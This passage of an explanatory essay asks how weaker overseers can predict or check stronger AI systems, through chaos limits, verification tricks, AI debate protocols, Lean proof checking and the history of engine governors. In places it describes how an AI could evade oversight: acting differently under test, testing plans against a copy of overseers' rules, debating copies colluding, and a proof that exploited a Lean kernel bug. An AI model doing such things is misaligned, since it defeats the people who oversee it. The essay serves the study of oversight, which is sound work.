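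Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend premise 1 as intuitively plausible, without claiming to prove it. They argue that deliberating means weighing reasons, and that nobody can know the result without doing the weighing. Lloyd's theorem supports part of this, since no general method can shorten every decision. But one can often know something about the result in advance. A chess program that considers only legal moves is certain to make a legal move. The program could store this fact about itself and still have to work out which move to make. Similarly, a system could know that its decision will fall within the safe set without knowing what the decision will be.

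They could answer that premise 2 covers only deliberations that affect the risk of harm, and that a chess program never deliberates about breaking the rules. But then the argument applies only to systems that might decide to cause harm, and not to those whose designers have removed the dangerous options.

The first supporting claim is about certainty. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that people often predict their own decisions with high probability, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. So the argument can't exclude a test showing that an AI system is very unlikely to do harm. They reply that the stakes are too high to rely on a probability without a proven margin of error, and that no reliable method provides one for systems of this kind. They also appeal to the good regulator theorem, but a regulator can satisfy it without being as complex as the system it regulates,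 so the theorem doesn't show what they need.

The second supporting claim fails if the system can't run the algorithm, perhaps because it has no access to its own code. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this answer ad hoc, since they don't know how to build a flexible learner that can't learn some particular simple thing. But keeping a file from a program is much easier than making the program unable to learn. Computer security specialists keep files from programs every day, though a very capable system might get around their protections.

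The third claim, that the algorithm must be simpler than the system, is the weakest. Repeated testing, which Rutt suggested for language models, takes far more computing than running the system once, but the test as a whole is no more intelligent than the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dismiss the idea of a "stupid but complex" predictor as purely stipulative, yet repeated testing is a crude version of one. The main weakness of repeated testing is that a system may behave differently in a test than in the world.

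### Foreseeing the result without the moves

Most controllers don't need to predict every action if they can predict the outcome. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* starts with why actions are hard to predict. Anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were weaker players, so they couldn't have predicted its moves without a computer's help, but they could expect it to win.

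Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how people considering a highly intelligent system become less sure of its next action and more sure of the final result. The exception is a very simple domain such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, named this state of mind after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character.

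A thought experiment on Arbital shows that the two kinds of prediction are separate. Suppose somebody playing against Deep Blue assigns a probability to each of its possible moves. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The player assigns the same probabilities to either program's next move, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue. An unexpected move from Deep Blue is probably a good one that the player overlooked, while an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably a mistake.

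All this depends on knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. If the friend were secretly driving somewhere else, the turns would look just as unfamiliar but the prediction would be wrong, and a better driver would be more likely to reach that other place.

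Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone can know an AI system's aims well enough to predict its behaviour in this way. They argue that if its aims are just a summary of how it behaves, using them to predict its behaviour is circular. If it acquires its aims in training, they may not be the intended ones. A robot that learns to find a red square in a maze may have learned to aim for red floors, and may start painting the ground red once it has paint. Programming the aims directly would solve the problem, but they see no prospect of doing this for the kinds of AI that look most promising.

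The charge of circularity goes too far, because inferring aims from past behaviour and using them to predict future behaviour is ordinary induction, which people do with one another all the time. The robot example is more serious, because both aims fit everything the robot did in the maze. No number of similar observations would tell the two aims apart. To do that, someone would have to give the robot paint somewhere it could do no damage.

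An observer may recognise some of a system's intermediate aims without knowing its final one. In Arbital's example, people could recognise the superconducting cables in an alien machine as a way of moving electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. An overseer might likewise notice that an AI system was collecting passwords, which could be enough reason to stop it, even without knowing what the system would do with them.

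A system can also foresee an outcome without being able to change it. Deep Blue's opponents could predict that they would probably lose, but this didn't help them win.

### How far ahead anyone can see

So far the difficulty has come from what the system computes. In a chaotic system, prediction is hard even when nothing in it is intelligent, because small errors in measurement keep growing. If an error grows by a factor of about 2.7 (the number *e*) in each period τ, a forecast that starts with an error ε and becomes useless when the error reaches Δ lasts for

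t = τ × ln(Δ / ε)

Measuring 1,000 times more precisely divides ε by 1,000, which extends the forecast by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, error-growth times. If τ is one day, that is about a week. A second extra week requires measurements a million times as precise as the originals, and a third requires a billion times the precision.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calculated how far ahead anyone could predict the path of a pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a bumper after 12 bounces. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom, so nobody, however intelligent, can predict more than 12 bounces. Someone who measures the position to the nearest millimetre can predict about two, so measuring it ten million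 times more precisely adds only ten bounces.

But a pinball player can keep the ball in play without foreseeing 12 bounces, by watching the ball and using the flippers when it comes near. If a controller could measure the ball and nudge it after every bounce, it would need only a little more than 2.3 bits of information per bounce, according to the data-rate theorem. A limit on prediction therefore doesn't limit control when the controller can keep measuring and correcting, but it is serious when the controller has only one chance, as with an action that nobody can undo.

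Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considers how fast an AI system could improve its own predictions. He responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by its *recalcitrance*, or resistance to improvement. If a more intelligent system can put in proportionally more effort and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by a fixed amount each year.

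He then asks how recalcitrant prediction is. In his model, the system starts with initial beliefs, called a prior, and updates them with data according to Bayes' rule. It can improve in four ways:

- It can compute the updates more accurately, but no more accurately than perfectly.
- It can compute them faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can't improve its prior by reasoning alone, because the prior is by definition whatever it believes before it has learned from data.
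- It can get better data, but only by interacting with the world.

Benthall concludes that a system can't go far by rewriting its own software and would need better hardware and data. He calls the argument suggestive and not decisive, which is fair. The argument puts limits on improvement but doesn't show how close any system is to them, and a system far below its limits could still improve enormously. AI companies also keep supplying new hardware and data, so an AI system doesn't have to improve in isolation. The argument is a better reason to think that access to hardware and data matters for control than to think that rapid improvement is impossible.

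### Whom the limits favour

When a process is chaotic, even a large advantage in measurement extends forecasts only modestly. Suppose an AI system could measure such a process a million times more precisely than its overseers. If the overseers could see 10 error-growth times ahead, the AI system could see about 24, less than two and a half times as far. This limit applies only to chaotic processes. In other areas, such as finding a flaw in software, nothing comparable holds back the more capable side. Even a small difference in foresight may also be decisive if the two are competing directly.

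Before release, the limits on predicting an agent mostly favour the developer, who can copy an AI system, reset it, run it slowly and conceal the test results. The system can't do any of this to the developer. After release, the advantage may shift to the system. It may have large amounts of data about its overseers, who can't reset themselves once it has learned how they react. Their rules may also become known, as with the tax office's software, and a system trying to evade them could then test its plans against a copy of them.

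The halting problem constrains inspectors more than designers, because a designer can discard any program that is too hard to analyse and build an easier one, while an inspector has to judge whatever someone else has built. Developers of large AI models are partly in the inspector's position, since much of what a model does comes from its training and not from anything they wrote. But an inspector can refuse to approve a system until its builder supplies evidence of its safety, and evidence is sometimes much easier to check than to find.

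## How a weaker system can check a stronger one

In the worst case, predicting a program's answer takes more computing time than the program itself has, but checking an answer it has already given can take far less. A jigsaw puzzle may take a weekend to complete, but a glance shows whether it is finished. When an AI system's work is also much easier to check than to do, an overseer with much less ability than the AI can still catch its mistakes.

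### Multiplying matrices and checking the product

Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, found one of the clearest examples in the 1970s. It involves multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. If A and B each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, their product has a million entries. Each entry takes 1,000 multiplications by the school method, so the whole product takes a billion.

Suppose somebody with a powerful computer supplies a matrix C and says that it is the product. The checker tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a list r of zeros and ones, and then works out whether

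A × (B × r) = C × r

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only a million multiplications, and the test does this three times, so it takes about 3 million. The two sides are always equal if C is right, and they differ at least half the time if C is wrong.

To see why, let D be the difference between the true product and C. The two sides are equal only if D × r is zero in every row. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d, say in column 8. In that row, D × r is d times the eighth coin toss, plus an amount that depends only on the other tosses. Changing the eighth toss from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, so the total can't be zero in both cases, and at least one of the two results reveals the error.

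Twenty tests, each with fresh coin tosses, let a wrong matrix through less than once in a million times. They take 60 million multiplications, which is 6% of the billion needed to multiply the matrices by the school method. The advantage grows with size. If the matrices are ten times as wide, multiplying them by that method takes 1,000 times as much work, while checking the result takes 100 times as much. The work of checking therefore grows as the two-thirds power of the work of multiplying.

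The checker has to keep the coin tosses secret until the matrix C is final, because anyone who knew them in advance could construct a wrong matrix that passes.

### Checking by asking questions

Freivalds' test needs no help from whoever did the multiplication, but a checker who gets help can do much more. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out again and asks the friend whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. So if the friend is right all twenty times, she can be confident that the balls are different colours, even though they look the same to her.

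In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* makes a claim and a *verifier* checks it by questioning the prover. The verifier must work in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. In 1992 Adi Shamir published the theorem IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions that interactive proofs can settle, and PSPACE is the set that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. The theorem assumes that the prover has unlimited computing power, but it doesn't assume that the prover is honest.

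The verifier relies heavily on a trick for checking enormous sums. For example, the formula 2x + y + xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1, has four values, 0, 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7. To prove this total, the prover adds the formula at y = 0 to the formula at y = 1, leaving x as a variable, and sends the result, 5x + 1. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 and 6, and confirms that they add up to 7.

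A prover who claimed that the total was 8 would have to send a different line, such as 6x + 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so they will almost certainly differ at an x that the verifier picks at random between 0 and a million. If x is 350, the false line gives 2,101 and the true one gives 1,751. The prover must now defend a false total for a shorter formula, in which x is 350 and only y varies. Each round removes one variable, and at the end the verifier works out the formula at a single point. With 50 variables, the sum would have more than a quadrillion terms, but the conversation would take only 50 rounds.

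This works only because the formula still makes sense when x is 350, even though x was supposed to be 0 or 1. Human judgement has no such formula. If x records whether a contract contains a certain clause, nobody can say what they would think of the contract when x is 350. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that IP = PSPACE no longer holds when a computation consults a black box, which gives answers without revealing how it reaches them. Human judgement is such a black box, and it is the main source of feedback for training an AI to do what people want.

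### Two debaters and a judge

A verifier can get round this problem if a second powerful system looks for the prover's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their zero-sum game, two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

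A dispute about counting prime numbers illustrates the idea. Suppose Alice says there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many are below 500. If she correctly says 95, her total implies 74 in the upper half, which is one too many, so Bob challenges that half. Alice must then split her count for that half in the same way. After about ten rounds, they are arguing about a single number, such as 961, which Alice calls prime and the judge finds to be 31 × 31. For the primes below a trillion, the argument would take about 40 rounds.

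Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any question in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge. Interactive proofs achieve this with one prover, but the judge of a debate doesn't need a formula because she looks only at real cases. Debates can also be short because they follow only one line of argument. For example, if Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, the decision may depend entirely on whether a passport will arrive in time.

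Whether this works with people depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They regard the claim as an empirical question, and experiments have given some encouraging results.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. If they don't, an honest debater can lose. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 1,000 plausible subclaims. Bob knows the conclusion is false, so at least one subclaim must be too, but finding it might take more computing power than anyone has. If he challenges one at random, he may have only a one in a thousand chance of picking a false one. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it arose unplanned in early experiments.

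Doubly efficient debate, the subject of the 2023 paper, avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. For a long legal contract, a human rater would see a fixed number of sentences however long the contract was. In the simplest version, the amount of human judgement doesn't grow with the length of the computation, so its exponent is zero.

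An amount that doesn't grow can still be large. People often disagree, so the protocol asks Alice for the probability that a rater would accept a step. She might say 3/4 for the statement that a study of caffeine and learning has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, raters vote, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4. The published protocol requires about

192 × (150K)² × ln 100

votes, where K measures how far a small bias in the judgements could shift the final answer. Even with K = 1, this is about 20 million votes on one step. Proofs of this kind rarely aim for small constants, so a practical version might need far fewer. But the number also grows as the square of K, and a long argument in which small biases add up can have a very large K.

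Writing everything out is also a burden that the original debates avoided. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) let Alice go back to breaking her claim into subclaims, but Bob now only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice must then choose an estimate that she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she has hidden a flaw so well that neither of them can find it, the obfuscation hurts her, because Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities and she can't show which of these is unreasonable.

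The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. If a conclusion needs all of 100 independent subclaims to be true and Bob rates each at 99%, the conclusion gets a probability of only 37%. The same doubts would barely lower the probability of a conclusion that needs only most of 100 tests to pass. The honest prover therefore needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion still holds when these probabilities change slightly. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem false, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

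| Protocol | What the judge must do | What honest debaters must be able to do | What the argument must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Judge the end of one line of argument correctly | Play perfectly, with unlimited computing power | It can be exponentially large, since the judge sees only one line of it |
| Doubly efficient debate (2023) | Judge any single step, reliably on average | Predict human judgements accurately and do somewhat more computing than the task takes | Short enough to write out in full, in steps that people could judge |
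| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Judge the smallest subclaims correctly | Find a stable argument (the prover) or match the opponent's computing effort roughly (the estimator) | Stable |

Papers from 2026 have reduced some of these requirements. *Debate is efficient with your time* shows that the number of places in the transcript the judge must inspect grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. *How to Avoid Debate* removes the need for a second debater when the computation is robust or when the black box behaves like a sufficiently simple formula, which allows a return to methods like the one for checking sums. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* shows that a single-prover protocol can replace any debate whose honest opponent is efficient, with the same guarantees.

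With two debaters, Alice and Bob, the judge depends on Bob's willingness to object. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a version of doubly efficient debate in which Alice wins automatically if nobody interrupts her. Bob has a reason to interrupt if Alice's win is his loss, but if both debaters are copies of one model, he may overlook exactly what she overlooks. They might also have learned to cooperate.

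### Proofs too hard for most of their readers

Mathematics already has checkers that are much less capable than the systems they check. The best known is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Its core, called the kernel, checks each step of a proof against fixed rules but can't come up with proofs itself.

In December 2026, Anthropic published a paper in which its model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude constructed one that doesn't. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, a Russian news report, described the five-page paper and the successful computer check. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how an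 outside group rebuilt the proof from about 3,750 lines of Lean and ran it through three separately written checkers, all of which accepted it. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

A proof can also be far too long for anyone to read. Anthropic reports that Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines. Reading one line a second without sleep would take five months. A computer with enough memory can check it. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, the mathematician who tried to compile it ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

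OpenAI's release of October 2026 shows what can happen without such a check. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did, and a valid Lean proof of their results could not have contained the error.

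### Someone has to say what to prove

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to make sure that it is the right statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks correct, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake makes the statement false, so no proof would pass. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because a valid proof can then pass and establish less than people think.

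For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't contain the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. One paper presents a proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. Anyone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code would have trusted it too much.

The invariant subspace problem carried a similar risk. In the 1980s, mathematicians had found counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class than the Hilbert spaces of the open question, so a careless definition could have made an old result look like a breakthrough. Go Check Yourself unpacked every definition in the statement and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces. The auditors also removed the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the claim false, and the proof stopped working,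 as it should.

Such checks get harder as the definitions get longer. The classification of finite simple groups, which another AI system has proved in Lean, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state. The Xena post reports that its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of one important family of these groups. It considers the system's success in proving the statement the best evidence that the statement is right.

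Most of the harms people fear from AI are harder to define than any mathematical group. Engineers can state and prove that a program never writes outside a certain folder, and they have verified some working software this way. Nobody knows how to write "this plan will not hurt people" in Lean. Even a narrower statement, such as "this medicine is safe", depends on facts about bodies that a proof has to assume, and if those assumptions are false, even a flawless proof gives no protection.

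Debate tries to replace the missing definition with human judgement, but human judges make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the human as a verifier who may carry out a check wrongly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. If those rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim passes one check at most 30% of the time, and five independent checks at most about 0.2% of the time. But if the same misunderstanding affects all five checks, they may be hardly better than one, and a capable AI could learn which misunderstandings people share.

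### When the checker itself is the target

A system that can't produce a valid proof might look for a fault in the checker. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance. The proof checker Lean accepted it, but the proof was invalid and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers' account of the fix. Three days later, according to that account, another researcher reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers released a fix within an hour of that report.

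According to the release notes for Lean (2026), the bug would have let a malicious program prove anything. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Using several checkers therefore helps a great deal against honest mistakes, but somewhat less against an attacker who studies all of them. Lean's reference manual recommends different precautions for honest proofs and possibly malicious ones. For the latter, a tool builds the proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and then checks it outside. According to the manual, this is meaningful only if the sandbox is safe and the statement is correct.

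A checker's task doesn't become more complicated as provers improve, so developers can keep removing faults from a small program whose rules stay the same. But attackers get better at finding the remaining faults, so people need to find them first.

### Is finding really harder than checking?

The general belief that finding is harder than checking rests on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. P is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, and NP is the set for which it can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. If the two sets were the same, finding such a proof, when one exists, would also take only polynomial time. Most computer scientists think they are different, but nobody has proved it. Even Freivalds' test is only known to be faster than the *known* methods of multiplication, since nobody has ruled out a method that is almost as fast as the test.

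In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by finding faster algorithms for 3-SAT. The hypothesis held that every method for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n, the number of variables. The problem is to choose yes or no for each variable so that every condition in a list is met, where each condition involves three variables. Checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the list, while trying every possibility takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (October 2026), a paper on the theory of oversight, already cites Claude's algorithm.

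This result makes the gap between finding and checking smaller than most experts had assumed, but it doesn't close it. P ≠ NP is a weaker claim than the hypothesis and could still be true. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis, yet it would need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 variables. The result also gives reason to doubt safeguards that depend on an AI being unable to find something, because AI systems are now finding the faster methods.

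With two competing debaters, part of the gap between their computing power and the judge's can be proved without relying on unproved assumptions, because the time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems take a long time to solve. In doubly efficient debate, the judge's work grows only as the logarithm of that time, provided that the judge's answers are consistent and the debaters can question separate copies of each other. If a computation goes from a trillion steps to a trillion trillion, the judge's work roughly doubles. But one debater has to follow the whole computation to find the other's mistake, so it needs about as much computing power as its opponent. The judge can therefore remain weak only if there is a second strong system that will report what it finds.

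## Engines, amplifiers and reactors governed by weaker controllers

The weak judge of a debate needs a second strong system to find the first one's mistakes, but engineers have often controlled powerful machines without a second strong system. Since the eighteenth century they have used far weaker devices, such as two spinning balls for a steam engine, a few resistors for a telephone amplifier, and slow-moving rods for a nuclear reactor. Each device worked for a particular physical reason and failed when that reason no longer held.

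### Two balls and a valve

James Watt's governor, which dates from 1788, has two heavy balls on hinged arms that hang from a vertical shaft driven by the engine. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and pull on levers that partly close the steam valve. The engine slows, the balls sink, and the valve opens again. The governor needs only enough force to move the valve, however much power the steam carries.

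Watt's partner Matthew Boulton had seen a similar device in a London flour mill, where it kept the millstones from separating as they turned faster. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* reports that the partners tried to keep their governor secret, but a competitor copied it in 1793 and it spread through England within ten years. *The birth of the global stability theory* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 75,000 steam engines in England had one by 1868, but that engines often ran unsteadily and accidents were common, because engineers had no theory to help them adjust the governor.

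Watt's governor doesn't hold the engine's speed exactly constant, even when it runs smoothly. Under a heavier load the valve has to stay further open, so the balls have to hang lower, which happens only if the engine turns a little more slowly. To remove this error, inventors added a part that keeps moving until the speed is right. Many of these more accurate governors were unstable.

### Why better engines ran worse

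Towards the middle of the nineteenth century, improvements in engine design made governors less reliable. Engines began to speed up and slow down repeatedly, which engineers called hunting. It happens because the governor's balls and the engine both take time to respond. When an engine that was running too fast returns to normal speed, the balls are still too far out and the valve is still too far closed. The engine slows too much, the valve opens too far, and the next swing begins. If friction doesn't use up enough energy during each swing, the swings grow.

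The physicist James Clerk Maxwell became interested in governors because he needed to keep a coil turning at constant speed for an electrical experiment. His 1868 paper *On Governors* lists four things that a small disturbance can do: grow steadily, die away steadily, swing back and forth more and more widely, or swing less and less. A governor is good only if it makes every disturbance shrink. Maxwell thought inventors had overlooked the swings because they naturally concentrated on how their machines were supposed to work.

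One of his examples was a governor built by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, whose strength was adjustable. As the strength went up, it corrected the speed faster and faster, until the governor began to dance and the main shaft to jerk. Maxwell found that this type of governor is stable only if

(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B

Here M is the inertia of the machine and B is the inertia of the governor's moving part. F is how strongly that part responds to excess speed, G is how strongly its movement brakes the machine, and Y is the damping, a resistance that increases with the part's speed. If M, B and F are all 1, the condition becomes Y × (Y + 1) > G. With damping of 1, the braking strength G has to stay below 2. Doubling the damping raises the limit to 6, and with no damping, any amount of braking makes the machine unstable.

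Maxwell therefore suggested adding resistance, either by hanging a weight in a thick liquid or by attaching a vessel of such liquid to the shaft, which would not affect steady rotation but would oppose changes of speed.

Ivan Vyshnegradsky, a professor in St Petersburg who later became Russia's finance minister, published his own analysis in 1876 and 1877. Grigorian, in *Vyshnegradsky, Ivan Alekseevich*, writes that people before him had studied the machine and the regulator separately, and the regulator only at rest. Maxwell had in fact already combined the two, but few engineers knew his paper. Sotomayor, Mello and Braga, in *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation in the Watt Governor System*, give a general version of Vyshnegradsky's condition for Watt's governor:

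friction × flywheel inertia × non-uniformity / mass of each ball > 1

Non-uniformity is how much the engine's steady speed changes when the load changes by one unit, so an engine with low non-uniformity keeps nearly the same speed under any load.

The condition explains how progress made engines unstable. Better machining reduced friction, larger valves needed heavier balls, faster engines had lighter flywheels, and factory owners wanted steadier speeds. Suppose the left side of the condition starts at 3. If friction falls by a third, the balls become a quarter heavier and the flywheel loses a fifth of its inertia, the left side drops to 1.28, and the engine is still stable. If the owner then asks for half the non-uniformity, it drops to 0.64 and the engine starts to hunt. Engineers had not designed the friction as part of the control system, so they did not notice that removing it would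 matter.

The condition doesn't include the engine's power. If one engine is a hundred times as powerful as another and its flywheel has a hundred times the inertia, a given change in load alters its speed only a hundredth as much. Inertia times non-uniformity is then the same for both, and the same governor would keep either engine stable, as long as it could move the valve. In the earlier model of required control, the exponent would be zero.

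Moving the valve was difficult, however. Bennett's *Development of the PID controller* (1993) explains that in most regulators of the period, the part that measured the speed also had to supply the force to correct it. Heavier balls supply more force but make the governor less stable. Engineers avoided this problem with relay governors, in which the balls control only a small device and a separate source of power moves the main valve. The measuring part could then stay light as engines grew.

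### Small tests and large shocks

Vyshnegradsky's calculation covered only small deviations and left out dry friction, the friction between solid surfaces. He conjectured that an engine that met his condition would also recover from large deviations. In 1885 the French engineer Henri Léauté showed that governors with dry friction may keep oscillating, and critics then questioned Vyshnegradsky's approach. According to Kuznetsov and colleagues, Alexander Andronov and A. G. Maier eventually proved the conjecture for Vyshnegradsky's own model with dry friction included.

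An engine that doesn't meet the condition can still appear stable. Furtat and Kuznetsov (2025), in *Divergence Method to Stability Study of Andronov-Vyshnegradsky Problem. Hidden Oscillations*, describe the governor by its damping and its stiffness, which is the strength of the force that returns the balls to their usual position. To meet the condition, the product of the two must be more than 1. With damping of 1 and stiffness of 0.75, the product is too low, but small deviations still die away because of dry friction, while larger ones do not. Testing such an engine with only small changes in load would therefore not reveal the problem.

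This can also happen without dry friction. In *Bifurcation Analysis of the Watt Governor System*, Sotomayor and colleagues studied a model without it and found settings at which an engine can either run steadily or oscillate indefinitely, depending on how it starts or how hard it is disturbed.

Furtat and Kuznetsov also consider engines with some *self-regulation*, where a deviation shrinks partly by itself. In their model, with damping of 1, a governor on an engine without self-regulation needs stiffness above 1. By the standard test for small deviations, moderate self-regulation (0.5 in the model's units) lowers this threshold to 0.25. The same governor can therefore be too weak for an engine without self-regulation but adequate for one with it.

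### Black's amplifier

In the 1920s, a long-distance telephone call passed through many amplifiers, because the signal faded along the wire. The vacuum tubes in them distorted speech a little, and their *gain*, the factor by which they multiplied the signal, drifted as they aged. These errors built up along the line. If each of 100 amplifiers has a gain 1% too high, the signal comes out 2.7 times as strong as it should be.

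Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Labs, thought of a solution on a Hudson River ferry in August 1927. His amplifier sends a small fraction β of its output back and subtracts it from the input. If the tubes have gain A, the input is x and the output is y, then y = A × (x − βy), and the overall gain is

y/x = A / (1 + Aβ)

When A is very large, this is close to 1/β and hardly depends on A.

| Gain of the tubes alone | Gain with feedback, β = 0.01 |
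|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 99.99 |
| 100,000 | 99.90 |
| 50,000 | 99.80 |
| 1,000 | 90.91 |
| 100 | 50.00 |

Halving the tubes' gain from 100,000 to 50,000 changes the output by only 0.1%, whereas making β 1% too large lowers it by about 1%. But β can be set by a few resistors, which amplify nothing and keep their values well. The amplifier is then about as accurate as its resistors, even though the tubes supply all the power.

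Feedback reduces the amplifier's gain from 100,000 to about 100. Engineers could make up for this by connecting more amplifiers in a row. Three have a combined gain of nearly a million, and if all three sets of tubes lost half their strength, the total would fall by only 0.3%.

In Black's amplifier, stronger tubes make the output more accurate with exactly the same resistors, the opposite of what people usually fear from powerful systems. The amplifier uses the tubes' surplus strength to correct their errors, so the resistors only have to provide an accurate comparison.

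Stronger tubes also make the loop harder to keep stable. A signal takes time to go round the loop, and at some high frequency it returns half a cycle late, so subtracting it has the same effect as adding it. If the loop still multiplies signals by 1 or more at that frequency, the amplifier oscillates on its own. A loop with A = 100,000 and β = 0.01 multiplies low-frequency signals by 1,000, so the designer has to make this factor fall below 1 as the frequency rises, before the delay reaches half a cycle.

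Black gave the problem to his colleague Harry Nyquist, who published a test for stability in 1932. As Bissell points out, an engineer can apply the test to measurements of how signals change around the loop, without a mathematical model of the amplifier. The measurements also show how much margin is left before the loop becomes unstable. Bode, who also worked at Bell Labs, found that designers can't make the gain fall steeply without also adding delay. His integral, which later constrained the design of the X-29, is a similar limit.

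### Neutrons that arrive late

A nuclear reactor runs on a chain reaction. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases energy and two or three neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The power is steady if each generation of neutrons is the same size as the one before. *Reactivity* measures the departure from this balance, so at a reactivity of 0.1%, each generation is about 0.1% larger than the last.

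A neutron generation in a reactor may last only 0.0001 seconds. If each generation were 0.1% larger than the last, power would grow about 2.7-fold in a tenth of a second and about 22,000-fold in a second. No motor could move a control rod fast enough to stop that growth.

Reactors are controllable because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium fuel arrive late. These *delayed neutrons* come from fragments of split nuclei that decay about 13 seconds after fission on average. They raise the average time between neutron generations from 0.0001 seconds to about 0.085 seconds. Using this average, power takes roughly 85 seconds to grow 2.7-fold at a reactivity of 0.1%. A fuller calculation, which accounts for fragments decaying at different rates, gives about a minute.

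This works only while the chain reaction needs the delayed neutrons to keep going. At a reactivity of 0.65%, the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, can sustain it alone. The table below uses standard figures for uranium-235, and its last column shows how much the power would grow in 18 seconds if nothing stopped it.

| Reactivity | Time for power to grow 2.7-fold | Growth in 18 seconds |
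|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about a minute | about 40% |
| 0.3% | about 7 seconds | about 13-fold |
| 0.5% | a little over 1 second | more than a million-fold |
| 0.75% | less than 0.1 seconds | the reactor would destroy itself first |

Raising the reactivity from 0.1% to 0.5% makes the power grow roughly fifty times as fast, which leaves almost no time to respond, even for a controller that had plenty at 0.1%.

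As long as the reactivity stays low, a reactor can be controlled with a tiny fraction of its own power, which runs the motors that slide neutron-absorbing rods in and out of the core. Apart from the effects of heat, the power level doesn't affect how fast the reaction grows. At a reactivity of 0.1%, a reactor producing one watt and one producing three billion watts would both take about a minute to increase their power by a factor of 2.7.

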